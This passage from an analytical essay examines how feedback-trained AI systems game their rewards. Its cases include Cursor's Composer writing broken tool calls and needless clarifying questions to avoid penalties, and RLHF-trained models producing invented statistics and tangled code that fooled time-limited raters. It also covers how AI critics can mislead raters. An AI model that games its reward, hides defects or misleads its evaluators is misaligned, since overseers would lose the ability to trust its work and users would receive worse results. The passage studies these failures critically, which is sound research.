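A second team at Meta came to a harsher conclusion about reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would keep talking, and judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found the same bias towards endings, since users often press thumbs-up as the conversation closes with thanks and good wishes.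 Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions. This may be why Meta's heart-trained assistant stopped asking clarifying questions. Approval rates also differed between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

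Nie and colleagues made trained annotators their main source of reward. The reward model scored their twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but among live users who engaged with it at all, engagement fell 2.9%. This reward model mispredicted users' behavior, a failure that P[Love] had avoided. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so switching to them did not make helpfulness the target.

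Nie and colleagues kept the models that predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversation in a smaller role, helping to rank candidate replies. The best replies became examples for the next version to imitate. This selection limits influence because it can only choose among replies the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards whatever scores higher.

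*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference at Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support. The researchers built one reward from 26 predicted user behaviours, including appreciation, insight, complaints and returning to the app. When they trained a model on this reward by reinforcement learning, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content, and simulated users disengaged more often.

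Their simulations also show how a single signal can mislead. Choosing whichever reply would make the user agree raised predicted retention almost as much as the full combination. Signs of distress also fell, which looks like a success for a mental health service, but the simulated users were writing shorter messages. Zhu and colleagues concluded that these users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

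For the live test, the researchers trained a model on pairs of replies that the full combination of signals had scored high and low, then compared it with the existing chatbot on about 6,700 users each. The share of users who came back rose by 2.15 percentage points after one day and 2.60 after seven, and users showed more insight as well as more agreement. This is better evidence than Meta's that several signals can restrain one another. But the researchers chose the weights by hand. They also did not test the single-signal versions on real users, because of the risk to vulnerable people, so the live test does not show how much of the restraint came from combining the signals.

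Developers can also draw on what users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' follow-up messages and conversation histories. Unlike a missing heart, a message such as "I meant Paris in Texas" identifies the mistake. The reported gains come from a fixed collection of conversations, so the model could not learn which replies draw friendlier follow-ups. The paper predicts larger gains from training continuously on a live system's own conversations, and that would let the model learn this.

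## Cursor's coding agent trained on what users do with its edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains on how programmers respond to the agent's edits. Programmers show what they think of the code by keeping it, rewriting it or complaining that it doesn't run. This feedback doesn't depend on users pressing a button, which few chatbot users do when they like a reply. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer this way. Composer is Cursor's own model, which reads and edits files and runs commands in a user's project.

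Words alone should influence this kind of signal less than they influence a rating. A friendly tone can lead a user to react with a heart, but it doesn't stop a program from crashing, and a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. Programmers can also usually test the code by running it, whereas the customer in the booking example couldn't check the reservation.

### A new version every five hours

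Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns what the users did into rewards, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the model's weights. The team then runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version goes live. All this takes about five hours. Speed matters because feedback on an old version is a poorer guide to the current one, and training on it makes the model more likely to take a habit past the point where it helps.

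Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by serving different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether these changes are relative. If they are, and users had kept 80% of edits before, they kept about 82% afterwards. They also don't give baselines, sample sizes, margins of error or the reward formula. Cursor, which sells the product, is the only source for these figures.

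Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar measurements the company uses to test the software around the model. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in a stack trace, the report a program prints when it crashes, was not. The second measure relies on an AI judge, but the judge assesses the user's words, which the agent can influence only indirectly.

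### When silence scores zero

Cursor first used live training for Tab, which suggests the next edit as the user types and handles over 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method, in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance, and making any other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejection.

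Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy makes a suggestion only above that threshold. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss fewer. This is a sensible result, because a typist loses almost nothing when no suggestion appears.

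Acceptance is still an incomplete measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise its Copilot assistant for accepted characters that stay in the code as well. That measure can favour long completions instead, since a long comment that nobody bothers to delete counts as a success. An early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its completions with comments, and GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary ones, although it doesn't attribute the padding to the retained-character measure.

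Cursor deliberately gave Tab a score of zero when it made no suggestion, but Composer's training left two ways to avoid a bad grade that Cursor had not intended.

### Broken tool calls

An agent acts by writing tool calls, structured messages that tell the editor to open a file or run a command. The editor can't carry out an invalid call. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, and Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

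Suppose an edit gets a reward of +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call gets no reward or penalty, because the example never reaches the algorithm. Training still makes broken calls more likely on such a task, because it makes failed attempts less likely and the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one. On a task with a 90% chance of success, an attempt averages +0.8, so training favours valid calls.

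Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate. The arithmetic requires only that the model can tell hard tasks from easy ones. Jain similarly presumes that Tab learned to estimate how likely users were to accept its suggestions.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it is never better than an attempt with some chance of success. If it scored −0.3, it would still be better whenever the chance of success was below 35%, so a mild penalty would only limit broken calls to harder tasks.

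Discarding any other class of bad outcome could create the same loophole. For example, some developers exclude runs that exceed the maximum length from training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites mixed results for this practice, including one study in which outputs grew too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from it at small scale and kept the overlong runs.

### Questions instead of edits

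In the other exploit, which used valid output, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not incur a penalty. Cursor's monitoring showed the share of responses with edits falling, and Jackson and colleagues say it would have dropped steeply if they had left the reward alone. They changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't describe the change.

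Unnecessary questions are harder to fix than the broken calls because a question is sometimes the right response. If the reward penalizes questions as much as failed edits, the agent will guess what an ambiguous request means, but if there is no penalty, it will ask whenever an edit looks risky. The right penalty depends on how much the answer would improve the next edit, which a reward based on a single turn doesn't take into account. Cursor separately tests how its models handle ambiguous prompts and whether they refrain from editing when the user has only asked a question, which at least covers mistakes in both directions.

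Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, learned to ask fewer clarifying questions, while Cursor's agent learned to ask more. Clarifying questions rarely earn a heart, but Cursor's agent could avoid having an edit rejected by asking one. In both cases, the reward for a turn without a finished answer changed how often the model asked questions, regardless of whether it needed the user's input.

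Both exploits worked by avoiding a grade, not by persuading anyone. The false-positive rate doesn't capture avoidance, which can improve a company's reported figures. Suppose Composer receives 1,000 requests, and users keep 90% of its edits on 800 easy ones and 30% on 200 hard ones. They keep 780 edits, or 78%. If Composer asks questions on all the hard requests instead, they keep 720 of 800 edits, or 90%. The persistence rate rises by 12 points, but users receive 60 fewer useful edits. There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's 2.28% gain, but the gain would be more informative alongside the number of requests that ended without an edit.

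### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and object when they don't get it. They see each attempted hack as a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training system.

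Part of this is convincing, since users can reject code for reasons that no test writer anticipated. Cursor's Federico Cassano also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment, a problem that live sessions avoid.

But the two exploits are weak evidence for the rest of the argument. Users presumably noticed when a broken call left their task undone, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the users' annoyance could not lower the reward. Users also saw the needless questions, yet the reward still favoured asking them until monitoring caught the problem.

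Monitoring also works without real users. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Monitoring tools exposed reward hacking on the synthetic tasks used for Composer 2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). User complaints help only if they affect the reward or if someone is watching for the pattern behind them.

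Jackson and colleagues correctly add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition makes the model better. But both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

### Defects that stay in the code

Users are much more likely to notice code that crashes or a feature that does nothing than a security hole, a failure that happens once in a thousand runs or a design that makes later changes harder. An agent could write code that silently discards an error, much as the assistant in Lang and colleagues' example redirected its error message. The user would have no stack trace to paste and would probably keep the edit. Cursor doesn't report such a case, but a reward based on kept edits and complaints would favour such code.

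Users sometimes keep code they know is mediocre because fixing it doesn't seem worth the time. If edits are scored by how long they last, one that is just good enough to leave alone can score as high as an excellent one. A tangled edit may even last longer than a clear one because it is harder to remove safely.

Independent evidence suggests that users do keep code with problems of this kind. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code without running it, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases persisted. Faster growth explains some of this, but complexity still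 rose significantly after the researchers adjusted for development speed. The study shows that code can remain in a project while its quality declines. It can't show what live training did to Composer, because most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its users could choose models from several companies.

Researchers disagree about how long agents' code survives. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from accepted contributions to open-source projects and found that developers did not modify agents' lines sooner than people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then varied nine measurement choices, such as whether to count individual lines or whole contributions. For code from Devin, an autonomous agent, the conclusion depended on these choices. Cursor's persistence figure must depend on similar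 choices, which the company has not published.

Rahman and colleagues also discuss a study by Xia and Miller, in which developers replaced agents' code about as often as people's but made corrective changes to agents' code at a 49% higher rate. If that finding holds, agents' code can survive at a normal rate and still have a higher rate of defects. However, the finding is fragile, because when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

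Live training can use only the earliest part of this record. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor wants to train each version on its own recent sessions. A defect that appears two weeks later will probably not affect the reward for the edit that caused it.

### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less. In March 2026, Naman Jain predicted in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the vast majority of development work would shift to long-running agents over the next year.

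This would make judgements scarcer. If a user who now reacts to the agent twelve times a day reacts only twice, Cursor will need six times as many users, or six times as long, to collect the same number of judgements. The live signal is already noisy enough to require large batches. Each judgement would also cover more decisions. When Composer 2 worked through a long task in stages during simulated training, Cursor applied the final reward to everything the model had written at each stage. Under such a scheme, a poor decision in the first hour gets credit if the user likes the result.

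In return, Jackson and colleagues expect each judgement to be clearer, because the user assesses a complete outcome instead of a single edit. A finished feature is easier to try out than a fragment, so users should be more likely to notice obviously broken work. Hidden defects will probably be easier to miss, because there is more code to inspect. CursorBench tasks already require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Few users will read every line after an agent has worked for several hours, and those who rely on its summary will depend on its claims almost as much as the customer who was told that a flight was booked.

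## Paid raters judging answers under a time limit

A paid rater grades work that someone else asked for. The rater doesn't need the flight booked or the code written, hasn't told the system about their job or marriage, and usually reads the answer after the conversation has ended. The developer can give the rater written guidelines, facts that the answer leaves out, and more time, and can ask a second rater to check the first.

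The policy can't predict who will grade it, so it can't single out the few graders who would reward harm, as the therapy chatbot did with two users in 100. If each conversation goes to a rater picked at random from 100 with the same mix of tastes as those users, encouragement earns a point 2% of the time and discouragement 98%, whoever the user is. The policy therefore does best by discouraging everybody. Random assignment doesn't protect against a weakness that most raters share. If invented statistics impress 60 of the 100 raters, inventing them raises the expected reward in every conversation.

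The policy also can't influence a rater's mood over several turns, although that mood may still affect the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require controlled experiments or evidence from the raters themselves. The policy has a harder time avoiding a grade, because the developer chooses which outputs the raters see. Cursor's agent could escape a penalty by asking a needless question, but a rater can mark down such a question.

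The remaining ways the AI system can influence a rater are persuasion and control over what the rater sees. A rater with the tool log can catch a false claim that the system made a booking, but only by reading the log, so the value of extra evidence depends on how much time the rater has.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues measured how well raters judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

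Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers for the reading task, and 10 experienced student programmers judged answers for the other task. The raters earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

The reward used in training came from automated stand-ins, not from these 45 people. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated judgements of similar arguments from an earlier study, and the other, called "general", learned from the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters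 (0.63). The experiment therefore tested whether tricks a model learns against a stand-in also work on people.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
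| Raters who made more errors | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The correctness of the answers barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up less accurate than chance. They probably also rejected more correct answers than before, because if about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself have raised approval by 12 points, twice the actual rise.

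The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before, but the answers had changed. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions' answers to the reading task contained invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained version's answers included plausible statistics and argued consistently for one side. The trained version's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the rater's first test.

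As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The persuasiveness therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself, so it matters whether the reward's flaws resembled those of real raters.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the models in that experiment did not learn to mislead humans. They had planned to build on the experiment and were rerunning its code when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases. They concluded that major bugs in the training setup were the cause.

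On the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument during training, but not the story. They could therefore judge whether an argument sounded good, but not whether it was true. The task-specific reward model had also learned its scoring without the stories, so it could not learn what a correct answer looks like.

The policy also usually lacked the necessary facts. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the policy could read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text still contained enough information to answer the question, and it answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Without those facts, a policy can do little better than guess and then defend the guess, and the reward model can't penalise it for inventing a quotation.

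The code for the programming task cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated about a third of them, and limited solutions to 384 tokens. A policy with little space might learn to write dense programs, and one that hasn't seen the whole problem might add complicated code to cover cases it has to guess. Either habit would make programs harder for raters to read, even if the policy were never rewarded for misleading them.

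Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, where the original policy had stayed near 50%. (The training curves start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%.)

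This is good evidence that a policy will learn to answer correctly when it and its grader both have the facts, but weaker evidence about what caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they no longer saw reward hacking. The newer model or the new prompts may therefore have been enough to remove it, which doesn't fit their summary's claim that the missing information alone caused the hacking. They also count a run as hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises, so they would not count a policy that earned more reward at constant accuracy, even though it would still have influenced its grader.

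The rerun had no human raters either. Chandna and colleagues reason, as Wen and colleagues did, that a policy generally has to fool the reward model before it learns to fool people. But the rerun's policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Even if they had become as convincing as in the original experiment, the overall effect would be less alarming. Raters would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers (28 wrong, with a false-positive rate of 70.2%), compared with about 24 when 51 are wrong and the rate is 46.7%.

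### The reply, and what is left of the finding

Chandna and colleagues included a reply from the original researchers in an earlier version of their critique. In it, the researchers describe the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argue that real raters with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article simulates them. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do the same. They still call the behaviour unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

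The point about intention is fair, since a flawed reward is not an instruction to lie. The point about realism is less convincing. A rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation or search for a name, and the raters in this study had the passage in front of them. The first author also told the critics that judges in the earlier study had lacked the full story but, as Chandna and colleagues answer, those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text or an opponent who argued the other side. Simulating a hurried rater explains why the grader lacked the story, but not why the policy lacked it too.

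The critique also says that the paper never mentions these features, which is a slight overstatement. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper leaves the story out of the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the table also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy a shortened version, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The bugs do the most damage to the paper's claim that its setup is standard RLHF.

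The measurements of the raters are still sound. Experienced people who were paid for correct judgments accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the originals. For the reading task, the result now supports a narrower conclusion: a model trained by a grader that lacks the facts can learn arguments that also fool people who have the facts but little time. Whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the grader has adequate information is an open question.

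The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-off text explained most of the effect. The experiment's reward also resembles what the raters actually did, which was to run a couple of easy tests. However, the result comes from ten raters and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Both experiments also used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by now.

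Carroll also co-authored the simulated-user study by Williams and colleagues, and so accepts that feedback can teach deception. Chandna and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is clear in theory and already visible in products trained on user feedback. They question how far standard training on annotators' judgements leads models to act on that incentive, and they call user and annotator feedback importantly different. The distinction is less clear in the setting they reran, because its reward model had learned from the preferences of a public website's users.

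### Length, polish and confidence

A policy can only exploit weaknesses that raters have, and other researchers have looked for those weaknesses directly. Most of their studies compare existing answers, so when raters preferred a longer or more confident answer, it may also have been a better one.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 crowdworkers gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. The crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves, so they fall somewhere between users and raters. In a survey before the rating task, they scored helpfulness and factuality as the most important qualities, at about 89 out of 100 each. But among answers to the same prompt, ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language as with the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities in the survey.

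Those measures are crude, and the crowdworkers' priorities did have some effect on their ratings. People who cared more about a quality preferred models that other participants had found strong in it. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings, so a developer would learn more about this bias from raters' comments on particular answers than from asking them what they value.

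*BA-DPO* (2026) shows how a model can learn a preference for longer answers. In MultiPref, a public collection of preferences, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 58.7% of judgements, and the longer one won 73% of those. The researchers trained a small model on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the chosen answers without a separate reward model. After training, the model's answers were 96 tokens longer than before. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in its own data, where length, sentiment and politeness each had only limited influence. The two results are compatible, because the 73% covers only pairs with a large difference in length, and a training algorithm can exaggerate a mild preference.

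Professional expertise does not remove the problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written each answer. The clinicians also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third in preference. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these rates can't rank their safety, but they show that a popular model can have a high failure rate.

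Surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than the safety scores did. But Elhassan and colleagues counted clarity and completeness as surface features along with length, and a doctor has good reasons to want a complete answer. It is more worrying when a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on accuracy or harmlessness. The rater had noticed the preferred answer's defect, and a training method that used only the preference would have discarded that information. To correct for this, the researchers reverse the preference in such cases before ranking the models.

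Scoring answers separately is not always better, however. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Scores against a detailed list of criteria matched it 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, and took more than twice as long. Detailed guidelines are supposed to be an advantage of using paid raters, but here they seem to have distracted the lawyers from overall quality. A developer could ask raters for both a comparison of general quality and a separate verdict on serious errors. Neither study trained a model on the judgements, so it is unknown how well either format would hold up against a model trained to score well.

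Confidence may be the most dangerous of these biases, because a policy can produce confident-sounding answers with no extra work. Chen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Evidence on agreeable answers is more mixed. In the experiments where people preferred flattering chatbots, participants acted as users, and in the collections that the team at Meta compared, only the website's users strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims. Raters with no stake in a claim may therefore be harder to influence with flattery.

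### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters also have to do the judging themselves to be independent of the policy. Someone with ten minutes to assess an unfamiliar program has an obvious reason to paste it into a chatbot. Wen and colleagues therefore disabled copying in the programming interface so that raters could not simply paste the code into ChatGPT, and during a trial period they removed raters who submitted verdicts in ChatGPT's style. They kept 10 of the 20 programmers they had hired, although they removed some of the others for carelessness rather than ChatGPT-style verdicts. For the reading task, they kept 35 of 45 raters, removing people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

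Those figures show that some paid raters used AI even in a small study whose organisers inspected the submissions, though they don't establish how common it is. A company that buys judgements in bulk can't inspect each one as closely, and a ban on copying doesn't stop raters from photographing the screen.

A rater who passes on a chatbot's verdict is effectively an AI judge and has the same weaknesses. The policy may then be rewarded for tricks that would not have fooled the person. If the chatbot is related to the policy, for example because the same company trained both, it may also overlook the same mistakes. Correlated errors like these make a second opinion less useful. If two raters each accept 40% of wrong answers and err independently, both accept only 16% of them. If both pass on the same chatbot's verdicts and it accepts 40%, they accept the same 40%, so paying for the second rater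 catches no additional errors.

Ordinary quality control could even favor raters who consult a chatbot, because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of reliability, and raters who use the same chatbot will agree more. Yang and colleagues similarly note that people working unaided may agree because they all rely on the same surface cues. A better check is to mix in questions with known answers that popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes a particular chatbot's mistakes is probably using it. Developers can also provide AI help openly, so they at least know which model their raters have consulted.

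## AI critics that help human raters find errors

A developer who expects raters to consult a chatbot can supply a critique model, which is built to read an answer and point out possible errors. The rater checks these and still gives the verdict. This makes better use of a rater's limited time, because confirming that line 12 of a program mishandles an empty list is quicker than finding the error unaided. But it also gives a second AI system some influence over the verdict.

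The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which found that people evaluating summaries of short texts identified about 50% more flaws when they saw a model's critiques. The critiques also helped people find the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but also wrote better critiques. Even these critiques seemed to leave out relevant knowledge that the models had.

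### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it with RLHF, so the critic itself learned from paid raters' feedback.

Someone rating a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or what the critique has missed. The researchers therefore had each contractor plant a subtle bug in code that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Each contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description, and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. Critics trained without planted bugs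 did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and invented bugs. CriticGPT's developers controlled this trade-off after training. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

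score = reward model's score + *m* × number of passages criticised

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a critique with two comments and 1.4 to one with five, and each comment adds a bonus of *m*. If *m* is 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. If *m* is 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of *m* would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting separate ratings for each value.

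### Contractors, critic and team

The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did.

The researchers also tested CriticGPT on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and that earlier raters had noticed. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to an unaided contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons. When a contractor had started from CriticGPT's draft, they preferred the resulting critique to an unaided contractor's in 60.4% of comparisons, which is not clearly different from the rate for CriticGPT alone. These assisted critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer trivial or invented complaints, though still more than critiques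 by unaided contractors.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters who saw critiques may also have accepted problems that did not exist.

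Raters' preference for a critique doesn't show that it makes their verdicts on the code more accurate. McAleese and colleagues measured accuracy directly in only one setting. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either, and an early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find each correct one but generated only one critique of each solution.

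CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It reviewed short pieces of code, whereas current agents change many files at once. Its developers also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, because testing this by training one policy with the critic's help and another without it was too expensive. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has yet been documented using this kind of assisted oversight in production.

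### How a critic can mislead a rater

A rater who believes in a bug that the critic invented will reject correct code. In one published example, CriticGPT made three comments on a short encryption program, and at least one described a nonexistent bug as confidently as the others. If false complaints are mostly about one programming style, training will steer the policy away from that style, even if it is sound.

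Omissions are harder to notice. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. The draft may plausibly have distracted them from other bugs, though this pattern doesn't prove it. The omissions were also systematic, since without the search over 28 candidates, CriticGPT tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

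Suppose that unaided raters accept 40% of wrong programs. With a critic, they accept 10% of those whose bugs it reports and 60% of those whose bugs it misses, because its silence reassures them. If the critic reports the bugs in 60% of wrong programs, the overall false-positive rate falls to 30% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%). But training then favours bugs that the critic misses, and as the policy produces more of them, the rate rises towards 60%, so the raters end up accepting more wrong programs than they would have without help.

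A critic is more likely to miss the policy's errors if both have the same blind spots. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the experiments started from the same trained model. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both summaries and critiques, so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its own mistakes. But such a critic probably shares the writer's misunderstandings too. Planted bugs are a poor test for shared blind spots because people chose the bugs.

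Training a critic on raters' approval adds another risk, because the critic can win approval with complaints that only sound expert. The planted bug limits this risk because the contractor knows whether the critique found it, but the contractor can't check the critique's other claims against a known answer.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how far raters defer to an AI fact-checker's verdict. Raters judged whether individual sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time on its own, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with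 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

The researchers then divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people and showed nine of the groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
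| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's 60.5% accuracy.)

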